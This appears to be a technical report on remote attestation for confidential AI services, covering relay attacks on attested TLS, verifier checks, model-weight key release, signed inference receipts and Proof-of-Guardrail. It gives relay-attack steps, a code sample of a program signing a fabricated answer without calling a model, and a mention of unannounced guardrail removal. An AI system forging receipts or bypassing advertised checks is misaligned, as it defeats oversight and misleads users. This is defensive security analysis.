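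An auditor who examines the bank's quote a year later can't tell from the quote alone whether the bank sent the 32-byte nonce at 10:00 that morning or the supplier made it up the week before the audit. The auditor needs to either trust the bank's account of when it issued the nonce or get a date from an independent log.

Timestamps are easier to use because the bank does not have to take part. Under Tsyrulnikov's rule, a verifier accepts a receipt if

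now − maximum age ≤ timestamp ≤ now + allowed clock error

If receipts can be at most five minutes old, one stamped 09:57 passes at 10:00 and fails at 10:03. But the software inside the TEE writes the timestamp, and on Nitro it takes the time from the host's clock. A compromised program could sign a month of postdated receipts in one afternoon and release each when its timestamp is current, and each would pass. Tsyrulnikov therefore distinguishes recentness, which a timestamp can support, from freshness, which requires a nonce.

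A counter increases by one with each receipt. If the bank sees receipts 41 and 43, receipt 42 may be missing. The counter resets whenever the software restarts, and a compromised program can write any number, so Tsyrulnikov bars verifiers from treating a counter alone as a defence against reuse.

### What a quote from start-up supports later

Software usually requests the quote for its signing key once, when it starts. Suppose the refund assistant did so at 08:00 on Monday, and the bank receives a record dated Thursday. If the record contains the quote's digest, somebody must have signed it after the quote existed, but that could have been at any time since Monday at 08:00. The quote also cannot show what happened after it was made. An intruder could have exploited a flaw in the assistant on Tuesday, copied its key and signed the record on another computer.

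The bank could request a new quote with a new nonce on Thursday. This would show that a machine with the right launch measurement was still responding and presenting the same key. It would not rule out Tuesday's intrusion, because the launch measurement is fixed at startup and does not reflect later changes. Frequent quotes and short-lived keys would limit how long a stolen key is useful, but would require more attestation.

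### Which machine has the client reached?

The bank also sends customers' messages to the assistant, so it needs to know who can read them. Such connections normally use Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol behind secure websites. In the opening handshake, the client picks a secret number *x* and sends *g*^*x*, and the server picks a secret number *y* and sends *g*^*y*. Both can then compute the shared secret *g*^*xy*, but an eavesdropper who saw only the two messages cannot feasibly do so. The server also sends a certificate for its name and signs the handshake so far with the matching private key. Both sides derive their encryption keys from the shared secret and the handshake messages.

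Mihalcea, Sardar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Security Goals and Use Cases for Integrating Remote Attestation* that ordinary TLS authenticates a server's network name but gives no assurance about its software. Attested TLS adds an attestation quote to the connection, often with the server's TLS public key in the report data. The client can then check that the server's key belongs to software with the expected measurements.

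Some designs no longer verify the server's identity. Sardar, Moustafa and Aura (2026), in *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing*, analysed Intel's RA-TLS and a draft IETF protocol, both of which send a quote in place of the usual certificate. The client learns what software the server runs, but can't distinguish the server from an attacker's machine running the same software, because both have the same measurements.

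This makes a diversion attack possible. According to the IETF draft *RATS Security Considerations* (2026), the attacker must control the network and have the attestation key of any one machine in the world. The attacker redirects the bank's connection to a machine they have compromised, then uses the stolen key to sign a quote with whatever measurements the bank expects.

Sakurai argues that diversion is a threat only if it leads to a machine where physical attacks are feasible, since a sound TEE running the same software should protect the data equally well. This holds only if extracting an attestation key requires physical access, but keys can be extracted from AMD's Milan processors without it. The bank can protect itself by requiring an ordinary certificate as well as the quote, or by checking the chip's identifier, as in TEE Anchor. Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues report that IETF participants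 have asked where a client would get trustworthy identifiers.

### How a relay attack works

Checking the machine's identity does not stop a relay attack, because there the quote comes from the right machine. Suppose the report data covers the bank's nonce and the assistant's TLS public key, and an attacker has copied the matching private key:

1. The bank's software sends *g*^*x* and a nonce, which the attacker intercepts.
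2. The attacker opens a separate connection to the genuine assistant and passes on the nonce.
3. The assistant returns a quote that covers the nonce and its TLS public key.
4. The attacker picks a secret *z*, sends *g*^*z* and the genuine quote to the bank, and signs the handshake with the stolen TLS key.
5. The bank finds everything in order and encrypts its messages with keys derived from *g*^*xz*, which the attacker can also compute.

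The attacker can then forward each message to the assistant and return its replies. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) calls this an endpoint-substitution relay, in which the genuine service still performs the expected computation while the attacker reads what the client sends. The bank might even receive genuine, accurate signed records with the right key and nonce while the attacker reads its customers' messages.

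If the report data covers only a nonce, the attacker does not need a stolen key for step 4. The attacker can sign the handshake with any key, because nothing in the quote depends on which key is used.

Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet tested seven methods of binding a quote to a connection, in a paper accepted for the ESORICS 2026 security conference. They considered designs that exchange the quote during the handshake, which they call intra-handshake attestation. They modelled each method in ProVerif, a program that searches for attacks by an adversary who can read, block and alter network messages, and found that none prevented relay. Four methods put a single value in the report data: the client's ordinary TLS nonce, a separate nonce for attestation, the server's public key, or the early exporter, a value that TLS derives at the start of a handshake. The other three combined the attestation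 nonce with the early exporter, with the public key, or with both.

None of the methods puts a secret shared by the client and the server into the quote. In the example, the bank shares *g*^*xz* with the attacker, who shares a different secret with the assistant. If the quote had covered the assistant's shared secret, the bank would have noticed that the two secrets did not match.

### What the attacker needs

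The two attacks require different things:

| | Diversion | Relay |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the quote | A machine that the attacker has compromised | The genuine service |
| Network position | Able to redirect the client's connection | Between the client and the genuine service |
| Stolen key | The attestation key of any one machine | The service's TLS private key, if the quote covers its public half |
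| Missing check | Which machine produced the quote | Whether the quote belongs to this connection |

*CVE-2026-33697 Detail*, the relay attack's entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), covers only one product, Cocos AI, a confidential-computing system for AI. The entry applies to versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 on both SEV-SNP and TDX. In those versions, the quote is tied to the server's temporary TLS key but not to the TLS channel, so an attacker must extract that key before relaying the quote.

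NCSC-NL's *CVE-2026-33697*, a notice from the Dutch cybersecurity centre, lists three ways to obtain the TLS key: physical access to the server, attacks that exploit a processor's speculative execution, and side channels such as timing. In slides from July, Sardar (2026) adds a flaw in the program's own code and keys that an outside party supplies while the service is running. The researchers are therefore right to stress that a relay does not require physical access, but in Cocos AI and similar designs it does require the TLS key. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-33697* (2026) reflects this in its severity score of 7.5 out of 10, which is for a complex attack by someone who already has some local access to the system.

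Sardar (2026) argues in *Relay Attacks in Intra-handshake Attestation for Confidential Agentic AI Systems* that attestation adds little and gives a false sense of security if it fails whenever the TLS key leaks. This answers the possible objection that stealing a server's private key also defeats ordinary TLS. In *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, Anjuna, a company that sells confidential-computing software, accepts the finding but objects to headlines declaring the whole technology broken. Anjuna argues that the researchers broke one way of constructing the protocol, and that the hardware and remote attestation itself are unaffected.

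These positions are compatible. An attacker who can read all of a TEE's memory will defeat any protocol, because that memory also holds the encryption keys for each connection. But a thief who steals a TLS key used for many connections can relay all of them until the key expires. Binding the quote to a connection's shared secret limits the damage from a single leak, because that secret is useless for the next connection. The TDX recipe for receipts covers a connection key and a nonce but no shared secret, so a connection that relies on this recipe is private only if the connection key stays inside the TEE.

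### How the affected projects responded

Cocos AI acknowledged the attack publicly in February 2026 and published an advisory in March. Its *TLS and TEEs* lists the other designs the researchers had found vulnerable: Meta's Private Processing, Contrast from Edgeless Systems, and a demonstration by the Confidential Computing Consortium (CCC), an industry group.

In a later post, *Beyond the Identity Crisis*, Oina and Miladinovic announced that Cocos AI's new design achieves "Level 2 binding". The researchers define three levels. At level 1 the quote is bound to the shared secret *g*^*xy*, at level 2 to the key that encrypts the client's handshake messages, and at level 3 to the key that encrypts the data the client sends afterwards, including customers' messages.

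Level 3 is hard to reach during the handshake. In slides from April 2026, Sardar shows that TLS derives the level 3 key from the shared secret and the handshake messages up to the server's last one. If the quote is one of those messages, the key depends on the quote, so the quote cannot contain a value computed from the key. Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues think intra-handshake attestation alone may never reach level 3.

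Errors in the code can also defeat a sound design. In August, Cocos AI published two more advisories, each with a score of 9.1. According to one, Cocos AI's software for SEV-SNP could accept a quote whose report data was empty or missing.

Edgeless Systems published an advisory on relay attacks against Contrast in July, and the CCC archived its demonstration code the same month. Privasys, a smaller developer, published several advisories in early September and moved its software to attestation after the handshake. Meta had originally used only the client's TLS nonce, which a relay can exploit without stealing a key. A security review by the firm Trail of Bits missed this weakness. Meta's updated specification combines an attestation nonce with the server's public key, so an attacker would now also need the private key. In September, Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues still considered Contrast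 and Meta's system vulnerable.

### Attestation after the handshake

The IETF's working group on this problem, Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport (SEAT), is considering two competing drafts. *Remote Attestation with Exported Authenticators* (Sardar, Fossati and colleagues, 2026) proposes attestation after an ordinary TLS handshake. The client sends a request over the established connection, and the server answers with a certificate message that contains the quote, a signature, and a code computed with a secret from that connection. IETF slides (2026) list the unchanged TLS handshake as a feature of the design.

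Once the connection is complete, both ends can derive an exporter value, a secret specific to that connection. If the report data covers this value, a relay fails even when the attacker has the TLS key. The attacker's connections to the bank and to the assistant have different exporter values, and the genuine assistant will only produce a quote covering the value from its own connection.

The rival draft, *Attestation in TLS/DTLS* (Sheffer, 2026), keeps attestation inside the handshake. Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues object that its report data still contains no shared secret. The draft has since added another attestation step after the handshake. They concede that this step may prevent relay, but argue that the earlier one then adds complexity for no benefit. Sheffer and several others co-authored both proposals. The CCC's demonstration had implemented an earlier version of the handshake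 design, which its authors withdrew in July.

Attestation after the handshake also leaves a gap, because a TLS connection is ready for use as soon as the handshake ends. According to the IETF's *SEAT* minutes from November 2025, Paul Wouters asked how to prevent an application from using the connection before attestation has succeeded. The bank's software would have to hold back customers' messages until it had checked the quote. A program that sent the first message early would expose it to whoever was at the other end.

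## How a verifier checks a record and what a pass supports

Suppose the bank wants to check the supplier's record before it connects the refund assistant to its payment system. The assistant runs in a TDX machine. Measured start-up software adds the digests of the container image and the configuration to RTMR3, then starts the refund program. When the bank sends a nonce, the program obtains a quote that covers the nonce and the program's public key. It then signs a record containing the quote's digest and sends the bank the envelope, the public key, the quote and the event log. The bank already holds the configuration and policy files it agreed with the supplier, and a list of measurements it will accept.

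The bank should run its checks on a computer that the supplier does not control. Phala's *Verification Guide* warns that a verifier inside the attested machine provides no security, because a compromised machine could fake the result.

### Nine checks in order

The bank's software stops at the first failure:

1. It checks the envelope's signature with the public key it received. This fails if someone replaced the policy digest after the program signed the record.
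2. It compares the payload type with the one label it accepts. A validly signed file of another kind, such as a proposed policy, fails here.
3. It checks the quote's signature and follows the certificates to a stored copy of Intel's root key, consulting Intel's revocation lists on the way. This catches a quote that the supplier wrote itself and signed with its own key.
4. It reads the TCB status and the debug flag. A machine in debug mode can have the right measurements while its host reads customers' messages.
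5. It recomputes the report data from the public key and the other inputs. A mismatch exposes a supplier that runs the approved program on one machine but signs records on another.
6. It confirms that the nonce among those inputs is the one it sent, which rules out last month's quote.
7. It replays the event log and compares the result with RTMR3. If the supplier loaded an extra debugging container and deleted its entry from the log, the values differ.
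8. It compares the registers and the logged digests with its reference values. This catches an altered refund program on a genuine, fully updated machine.
9. It parses the statement, checks the predicate type and the quote's digest, and compares the configuration and policy digests with those of the agreed files. A policy file with a limit of 5,000 fails here. The image and configuration digests must also match the event log.

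The verifier does not parse the statement until the last step because the public key arrived with the record. Anyone can create a key and sign a false record with it, so the signature proves little until the quote has linked the key to the program. The verifier also checks the quote's signature before reading the debug flag, because the supplier could otherwise have made up the flag's value.

Other parts of the order are a matter of convenience. Atlas, an open-source verifier, has no separate record to check, so it starts with the quote. According to its *Verification steps*, it then confirms that the report data covers the nonce and a value specific to the connection, before replaying the event log and comparing the measurements.

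The bank's record doesn't need its own nonce. The record includes the quote's digest, which nobody could have computed before the bank chose the nonce inside the quote, so the program must have signed the record after that. Tsyrulnikov's receipts can carry a separate nonce, and if the quote also covers one, the verifier must check that the two are equal.

Those receipts also contain copies of the measurement registers. The signing program writes the copies, so Tsyrulnikov requires verifiers to compare each one with the quote, byte for byte. The program also chooses which registers to copy, and on TDX the ones that identify the application are optional. A receipt that omits them would still pass this comparison if the copies it does contain match the quote, so the verifier needs its own list of required registers.

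A verifier can report success after making only some of these checks. dstack's verification tool returns `is_valid: true` after it has checked the quote, the debug setting, the operating system and the event log, according to Phala's *Verify the Platform*. Phala's separate checklist for the application includes the configuration hash, the image digests and the expected nonce or key in the report data. A bank that relied on `is_valid` alone could miss an altered refund program. Tsyrulnikov requires verifiers to report whether they checked only the receipt or also the hardware evidence.

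The bank can test its verifier by giving it faulty records. Tsyrulnikov supplies 19 test receipts, 17 of which contain a deliberate fault, and the result a correct verifier should return for each. For example, a receipt signed with the wrong key should produce `SIG_FAILED`, and one with an old timestamp should produce `TIMESTAMP_STALE`. These receipts test only the receipt checks, so the bank would also need faulty quotes and event logs.

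### Where reference values come from

The comparison with reference values depends on the quality of the list the bank uses. If the supplier provides the list, a match shows that the machine runs what the supplier registered. The bank would notice a later change, but a program that copied every message to disk would match if the supplier had registered it from the start.

If the source code is public, the bank can build the image itself and calculate what the registers should contain. This requires a reproducible build, in which anyone who compiles the same source code gets exactly the same bytes. Ordinary builds often aren't reproducible because tools insert the current time, store files in a different order or download a newer library. The developer has to prevent all of these in the build instructions. For dstack, the bank doesn't need TDX hardware to calculate the values, because a tool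 called dstack-mr reimplements the measurement process, as zkSecurity reports.

Phala's *Verifying Attestation* notes that reproducible builds remove the need to trust any build service. The bank still depends on the compiler, which could insert a back door into every copy anyone builds. A matching build shows where the program came from but not whether it is any good, so the bank also depends on somebody having read the source code.

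Tinfoil considers rebuilding the image suitable for an occasional audit but too slow for every connection, so its client software relies on signed build provenance, the measurements that GitHub signs for each release. Auditors can rebuild the image to check those measurements.

Phala lists compromised build infrastructure among the threats that image provenance prevents, and accepts either a signed build or a reproducible one as provenance. Only a reproducible build can reveal a compromise of the build service. An attacker who controlled the service could have it build a malicious image and sign its digest. The signature would verify, but a rebuild elsewhere would give a different digest.

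The bank could also accept a signed statement from a third party. An auditor might read the supplier's secret code under a confidentiality agreement, build it and sign a statement listing the resulting digests. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2026) recommends signed claims of this kind for models, and notes that the recipient must first decide whether to trust their author. The bank would have to judge the auditor's competence and independence, and ask who pays for the work.

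Kerner reports that Cohere plans to release its serving code so that independent auditors can confirm that the software doesn't log, export or leak data.

### Certifying secret code without showing it

A supplier may refuse to show its code even to an auditor. *Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) proposes a form of property-based attestation for this case. The bank learns that the running program has a property, such as passing a specific security test, without seeing the program. The proposal uses two more TEEs, one to build the program and one to audit it.

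The supplier first gives its source code and build settings to the building TEE. This compiles the program and produces a quote whose report data is

H(*h*ₛ, *h*_c, *m*)

where *h*ₛ is the digest of the source code, *h*_c is the digest of the build settings and *m* is the measurement that the finished program should have. The supplier then gives the same source code and settings to the auditing TEE, which runs tools such as a vulnerability scanner, a proof checker or an AI code reviewer. Its quote has the report data

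H(*h*ₛ, *h*_c, *h*ₐ, *audit settings*, *verdict*)

where *h*ₐ is the digest of any private material that the audit needed, for instance a mathematical proof. The bank receives the audit settings and the verdict in full, but only digests of the rest. With invented digests, its evidence might look like this:

```
Build quote:  source 51aa…, settings 03fe…  ->  measurement 7d0e…
Audit quote:  source 51aa…, settings 03fe…  ->  verdict
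Live quote:   measurement 7d0e…
```

The bank checks all three quotes against the chip maker's certificates. It also checks that the build software and the audit software match their public releases. The two matching source digests show that the audit covered the code that went into the build, and the two matching measurements show that this build is now running. If the supplier had submitted a harmless program for audit and deployed a different one, one of these comparisons would fail.

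The same method works for secret model weights, which need no build step. An auditing TEE with a confidential GPU could run a benchmark that measures the model's resistance to prompt injection, an attack that uses instructions hidden in a document to take over the model. The TEE could then certify the score together with the weights digest. The refund assistant's server would have to be open source for the bank to trust the weights digest the server reports.

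The bank now has to trust the audit tools instead of the supplier's word for the reference values. Imamura takes the tools' quality as given. A proof checker can establish a theorem about the code under stated assumptions, while a fuzzer, which feeds a program large numbers of unusual inputs, can show only that no failure was detected during the test. A malicious supplier could study the public tools and write a back door that they don't detect.

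The supplier also chooses which certificates to show, so it could run fifty audits and present only the three with good results. Imamura therefore advises relying parties to specify the audit settings they require. If the bank names the tools, the rules and the length of each test in advance, the supplier cannot substitute an easier audit, but it can still revise its code privately until the code passes.

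Who operates the auditing machine also matters. A supplier that hosted its own audit could extract a signing key, as in the TEE.fail attack, and forge a verdict. A dishonest outside host might steal the supplier's source code. Imamura recommends a neutral host with no reason to do either, such as a large cloud company.

Imamura's prototype implements a small part of the design. It runs a syntax check and the security scanner Bandit on a Python script inside Intel SGX, then produces a quote that covers the results and the script's digest. It has no TEE for the build step and does not connect the audit to a running service.

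### From a valid signature to a policy that holds

When all nine checks pass, the bank might conclude that the refund assistant follows the agreed policy. That conclusion needs four premises:

| Premise | Checks that support it | What else must be true |
|---|---|---|
| This key signed the record | Envelope signature, payload type | Nobody can forge signatures under this algorithm |
| Measured software held the key | Quote signature and certificates, TCB and debug status, key match, nonce | The chip is sound, and the software created the key and kept it secret |
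| The measurement matches known software | Event log, reference values | The reference values are trustworthy and cover everything that affects the program |
| That software enforces the policy | Configuration and policy digests, but only in part | The code applies the policy to every refund |

Suppose the assistant can compensate a customer with a refund or a "goodwill credit". The refund code compares each amount with the limit in the policy file, but the programmer who later added credits forgot to include that comparison. The program is the one the bank approved, it loads the right policy file and its key has never left the TEE. Every check therefore passes, even though a persistent customer can obtain a credit of 5,000.

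A signature shows who vouched for certain bytes, but it cannot prove that the software enforces the policy, because enforcement depends on what the program does in every situation. The bank could ask an auditor to sign a statement that the code applies the limit to all payments. The signed statement would be good evidence of the auditor's opinion, but the reliability of that opinion would depend on the quality of the auditor's work.

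A machine-checked proof could give stronger support, and an auditing TEE could certify that the proof is valid. The support would come from the proof and would cover only the rule as written. If the rule's definition of a refund left out goodwill credits, the proof would be valid but the credits would still have no limit.

Tsyrulnikov explicitly assumes that the signing software computes its hashes over the data it actually processed and fills in its claims accurately. If that assumption is false, the software can sign a well-formed receipt for a response that the model never produced.

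### Three classes of claim

The bank can confirm only some of the entries in its record. Tsyrulnikov sorts the claims in a receipt into three classes. A *self-asserted* claim is supported only by the signature of the software that made it. The recipient can confirm an *externally corroborable* claim by comparing it with something they hold independently, such as a file or a known digest. An *attestation-corroborable* claim becomes credible once a verifier has validated the quote and compared the claim with it. Of the 18 claims in Tsyrulnikov's format, 12 are self-asserted, four are externally corroborable and two are attestation-corroborable.

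Applied to the statement in the bank's envelope, the classes come out as follows:

| Field | Class | What the bank can do |
|---|---|---|
| `_type` | Self-asserted | Require the exact value |
| Subject `name` | Self-asserted | Nothing, since the supplier chose the name |
| Subject `digest` (container image) | Attestation-corroborable | Compare it with the event log, after replaying the log against the quote |
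| `predicateType` | Self-asserted | Require the exact value |
| `configuration` | Attestation-corroborable | Compare it with the event log in the same way |
| `policy` | Externally corroborable | Hash the agreed policy file |
| `weights` | Externally corroborable | Compare it with the digest that the model's developer published |
| `quote` | Attestation-corroborable | Hash the quote it received and validate that quote |

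The envelope's `payloadType` is also self-asserted, and the bank requires an exact value. The signature does not cover `keyid`, so it ranks below all three classes. The `sig` field holds the signature and contains no claim.

A field's class depends on how the supplier built its system. If the start-up software did not record the configuration digest in RTMR3, `configuration` would be only externally corroborable. The supplier could move `policy` up a class by having measured start-up software record the policy digest in that register.

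A matching policy digest confirms which file the record refers to, but not that the program applied that file, so the term "externally corroborable" can sound stronger than it is.

Some records also describe their own security. Each of Tsyrulnikov's receipts has a `security_mode` field, which the software sets to either "production" or "evaluation". The value "production" earns no trust, because a program that copies customers' messages to an attacker can write it as easily as an honest one. In terms of probability, the flag would be useful evidence only if the ratio

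P("production" | sound system) / P("production" | unsound system)

were well above 1. An attacker who wants the bank to accept a record will always write "production", so the ratio is at most 1.

The bank can use the field to reject receipts from an honest test system that labels itself "evaluation", before anyone mistakes them for the real service's. Tsyrulnikov permits no other use of the field. According to the proposal, the IETF group that standardised attestation tokens removed a similar self-declared security level before publishing its standard as RFC 9711. The debug flag in a quote deserves more weight because the hardware reports it and the refund program cannot change it.

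### Releasing a key after a pass

The nine checks cover only the machine that the bank examined. The supplier could still send some customers to a different one. The bank can prevent much of this by withholding something the assistant needs, such as the key that decrypts customers' account data, from any machine that has not passed the checks.

Model developers can protect their weights in the same way when a model runs on someone else's computers. NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* describes the sequence. The developer encrypts the weights, prepares the virtual machine's image and stores the decryption key with a policy for releasing it. The operator starts the machine. A verifier sends it a nonce and checks the CPU and GPU evidence against reference values. If the evidence passes, a program called a key broker sends the key over a secure channel, and the machine decrypts the weights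 in protected memory. The service accepts requests only after this step.

The Weight Custody Manifest, which the confidential-computing company OPAQUE released in September 2026, is a proposed open standard for AI models whose weights are held on a customer's servers. Pogorelec (2026) explains in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* that builders currently have no technical means of enforcing a contract once their weights are on those servers. Imran Siddique, OPAQUE's chief platform officer, describes the design in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*. The manifest identifies the weights and lists the measurements of approved serving software. Both the model's builder and the custodian that runs the key broker sign it.

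To get the model key, the serving machine asks the broker for a single-use challenge and creates a temporary key pair. Its quote covers the challenge and the temporary public key. The broker checks the evidence and encrypts the model key to that public key. An attacker who forwarded another machine's quote would receive an encrypted key that only the other machine could open. The broker must also decide in advance which manifest it accepts. Otherwise an attacker could write a more permissive manifest, sign it with new keys and present it as the policy.

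OPAQUE's public demonstration shows how the broker decides whether to release a key, but it doesn't show the hardware protection. In Siddique's run, the broker released the key for the approved measurement and refused it for a changed one, with the reason `measurement not in accepted_measurements`. The broker and workload ran in a single ordinary Python process. The evidence was synthetic, the key was a placeholder, and the demonstration loaded no weights. The accompanying suite of 91 tests passed, but it uses synthetic certificate roots and skips the cryptographic checks on GPU evidence. Siddique calls it a self-test, not an independent certification.

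According to Pogorelec, OPAQUE says it has also run the exchange on an Nvidia H100 and on AMD and Intel confidential servers at Azure and Google Cloud. Users of the public demonstration cannot confirm that result, so a builder would have to repeat the test on the machines it planned to use.

A key broker must also identify the program requesting a key. Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* describes why this is difficult with Kubernetes, the widely used software for managing containers. The company measures a whole server node when it starts, before anyone knows which containers will run there. Two groups of containers on the same node therefore have the same launch measurements, and a broker that checked only these would give either group the other's keys. The company had to add an identity for each workload. Its policy denies a key to a container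 that has the approved image but different start-up arguments.

Schambach and colleagues point out a similar problem with administrators. A Kubernetes administrator can open a command session inside an attested virtual machine, with nearly the same access as its owner. Their system first attests the virtual machine and its GPU. A measured part of the operating system then hashes the AI application, and the key service releases secrets to the application only if its hash matches the policy. The system also disables memory dumps so the administrator cannot copy the keys from the application's memory. In their benchmarks, this extra layer added no measurable delay beyond that of the confidential virtual machine.

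When a pass triggers key release, a mistaken approval can lead directly to the loss of model weights. Siddique notes that attestation does not remove a weight-export function from an approved serving program. Pogorelec notes that a verifier cannot tell from a valid signature whether the attestation key was authorised or had been extracted from the hardware by an attacker. In either case, the weights could leave the protected machine even though the broker followed its policy correctly.

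The Weight Custody Manifest also requires the serving machine to renew its authorisation at set intervals. If a renewal fails, the machine must stop serving and erase the key. This limits how long a compliant machine can continue after the builder withdraws approval. However, the erasure depends on the machine's own software, and Siddique acknowledges that the reference code alone cannot prove the key has been erased from memory. An operator who had already copied the decrypted weights could keep using them after the authorisation lapsed.

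## Evidence about a single response or test result

The nine checks support the claim that the bank's supplier started approved software on sound hardware, but they do not connect that software to any particular answer. Suppose a customer complains on Thursday that the assistant promised a refund of 120 and never paid it, and the supplier produces a transcript in which the assistant refuses. Monday's start-up quote is consistent with both accounts, because it contains a measurement of the program and nothing about the conversation.

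To settle the dispute, the bank needs a signature that covers the answer itself, made with a key that the supplier could not use outside the measured program. The same applies to a safety test score, which is also a program output that a supplier could misreport.

### A quote for every answer, or one attested key

One way to get such a signature is to put the answer in the quote. The program hashes the request *x* and the response *r* together and asks the hardware for a new quote with

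report data = H(*x*, *r*)

The customer hashes the exchange they saw and compares the result with the quote. If nobody has sent the same request before, the request also serves as a nonce.

The program can instead sign each answer with its own key. At start-up, the hardware signs a single quote that ties this key to the measured software, and the program can then sign many thousands of answers without another quote.

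| | Fresh quote for each answer | Key attested once |
|---|---|---|
| Signer of the answer | The hardware | The program in the TEE |
| Hardware signatures | One per answer or batch | One at start-up |
| What an attacker needs to forge answers elsewhere | The hardware's attestation key | The program's signing key |
| What a compromised program can do | Get quotes for invented answers | Sign invented answers |

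With fresh quotes, the program has no signing key for an intruder to steal, so the intruder would have to stay inside the TEE or extract the hardware's key to keep producing false quotes. Fresh quotes give no protection while the intruder controls the program, because the program can request a quote for any text.

Speed is a weak reason to choose between hardware quotes and an attested key. Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, timed both methods on a TDX machine with an Nvidia H100 in confidential mode, using models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When several parties asked questions about one private document, hardware quotes added 0.07 to 0.13 per cent to the running time, and an attested key added 0.003 to 0.005 per cent, about 24 times less. Generating the text took far longer than either.

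A busy service can also spread one quote over many answers with a Merkle tree, a tree of hashes like the one in dm-verity. With four customers, the program hashes each exchange to get *L*₁ to *L*₄ and puts this root in the quote:

root = H(H(*L*₁, *L*₂), H(*L*₃, *L*₄))

The third customer receives *L*₄ and H(*L*₁, *L*₂), computes *L*₃ from their own conversation, and can then rebuild the root. For 1,024 customers, each would need only ten extra digests. A random salt in each exchange's hash prevents customers from guessing one another's answers. However, no customer can check an answer until the program has completed the batch.

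### The Attested Inference Receipt

Tsyrulnikov's Attested Inference Receipt uses an attested key. After each request, the program inside the TEE signs a COSE_Sign1 message, typically smaller than a kilobyte. Four SHA-256 digests connect the receipt to other evidence:

| Field | What the program hashes | How the bank checks it |
|---|---|---|
| `model_hash` | The model's files, under one of the three schemes described earlier | Compares it with the developer's published digest |
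| `request_hash` | The request | Hashes the request that the customer sent |
| `response_hash` | The response | Hashes the response that the customer received |
| `attestation_doc_hash` | The raw quote, without its certificates | Hashes the quote, then validates it |

In the refund dispute, the customer could produce the assistant's promise and the receipt for it. If the promise matches `response_hash` and the signature and quote are valid, the supplier can hardly deny that its program sent those words.

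Each receipt covers one request to one model. An assistant that called the model once to interpret the complaint and again to decide on the refund would produce two receipts, and the format has no field to link them. Tsyrulnikov lists possible additions for a later version, including a digest of the previous receipt and separate digests for the system prompt, retrieved documents and tool calls.

The receipt would not prove that the model wrote the promise. The bank would like to know that *r* = *M*(*x*), meaning that the model *M* produced response *r* from request *x*. The receipt commits the program to *x* and *r* but does not test the relation between them. A program could contain these lines:

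```
answer = "Your refund is on its way."
sign_receipt(model_hash, sha256(request), sha256(answer), quote_hash)
```

This program never calls a model, yet all four digests in its receipt would match. Someone has to read the measured code to confirm that it passes the request to the model and hashes the model's response.

An honest program may also change the text it passes between the customer and the model. It might add the bank's instructions and the customer's account history to a request, cut an old part of the conversation, or filter the model's reply. Tsyrulnikov lets the program define which bytes count as the request and the response, so two customers could send identical messages, get opposite answers and hold receipts with the same `request_hash`.

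Like an unsalted policy digest, a receipt can let anyone who guesses a short answer, such as "Approved" or "Refused", confirm the guess. A secret salt prevents this, but the customer then needs the salt to check their own receipt.

The receipt also leaves out the GPU, because it covers only the CPU's TEE. Tsyrulnikov tested the software in February 2026 on a Google machine with an H100 in confidential mode, and the receipt contained TDX measurements but nothing about the GPU. A machine with an unprotected GPU would produce a receipt in the same format, so the draft forbids presenting a receipt as evidence of GPU protection. The bank would need the GPU's own report, or measured CPU software that won't start without checking one.

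The format is also at an early stage. The IETF's record lists version 02 of Tsyrulnikov's draft, dated 5 July 2026, as "Work in Progress". The draft expires on 6 January 2027 unless a new version replaces it. Anyone can submit such a draft, so it is not a standard just because it appears on the IETF's site. Tsyrulnikov describes the reference software as a demonstration.

### A chain of statements

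The Trusted Model Environment, Duddu and He's system, gives a verifier a more detailed account of how an answer came about. It lets several parties use a language model on data that they do not want to show one another. One hospital might hold a patient's notes, for example, while a doctor elsewhere asks whether they are consistent with angina. The system produces three linked statements for each answer:

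σ_model = Sign(H(*weights*), *nonce*)

σ_input = Sign(H(*private input*), *nonce*)

σ_answer = Sign(H(*system prompt*, σ_input, σ_model, *answer*), *nonce*)

The last statement includes the first two, so nobody can later pair the answer with a different model or input without invalidating that statement. A verifier who cannot see the private input can still compare its digest with one the owner published. Unlike Tsyrulnikov's receipt, the chain also covers the system prompt.

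The links still depend on the measured code. A script inside the TEE hashes the inputs and outputs after the computation finishes, and a faulty script could sign the digest of a document that the model never processed. The script also hashes the weights only once, at start-up, and reuses that digest for every answer. Hashing the weights took 58 to 65 seconds per model.

Two further statements cover a filter that tries to keep private details out of the answers. A second model checks each answer for such details and runs again to rewrite the answer if it finds any. The signed verdict records the checking model's conclusion, which may be wrong. In one test, in which parties looked for categories shared by their private sets, the checker caught 75 per cent of the leaks from one model and missed 13. An answer containing a missed leak could still carry a valid statement that the checker had found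 nothing. The filter also added much more time than the signatures. A check took 8.6 seconds and a rewrite 29.4 seconds, compared with 1.9 to 3.2 seconds for the original answer.

### Proof-of-Guardrail

*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built to produce signed evidence that a guardrail ran. A guardrail is a program that checks an AI agent's inputs, tool calls or replies and can block them. A developer may advertise a guardrail but leave it out, and users cannot inspect the agent because its instructions are a trade secret.

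Jin and colleagues put the guardrail in an open-source wrapper program. The TEE measures the wrapper when it starts, and the developer then loads the private agent into the wrapper. All traffic between the agent and its language model passes through the wrapper. For each message, the wrapper produces a reply and a fresh quote covering H(*x*, *r*). The user calculates the expected measurement from the public source code and checks the quote against it, without learning the agent's instructions.

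Tests of the system used OpenClaw, an open-source agent that uses tools and chats on its owner's behalf, running on AWS Nitro with GPT-5.1 as its language model. One guardrail was Llama Guard 3, an 8-billion-parameter model that classifies text as safe or unsafe. The other was Loki, which looks up an answer's factual claims on the web.

In simulated attacks, verification detected a changed line of guardrail code in 10 of 10 trials, a changed byte in the attestation quote in 100 of 100, and a changed reply in 100 of 100. These results show the hash and signature checks work as intended. Jin and colleagues did not test how hard it is to get a harmful reply past an unmodified guardrail.

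The TEE made each step 25 to 38 per cent slower:

| Step | In the TEE | Outside it | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
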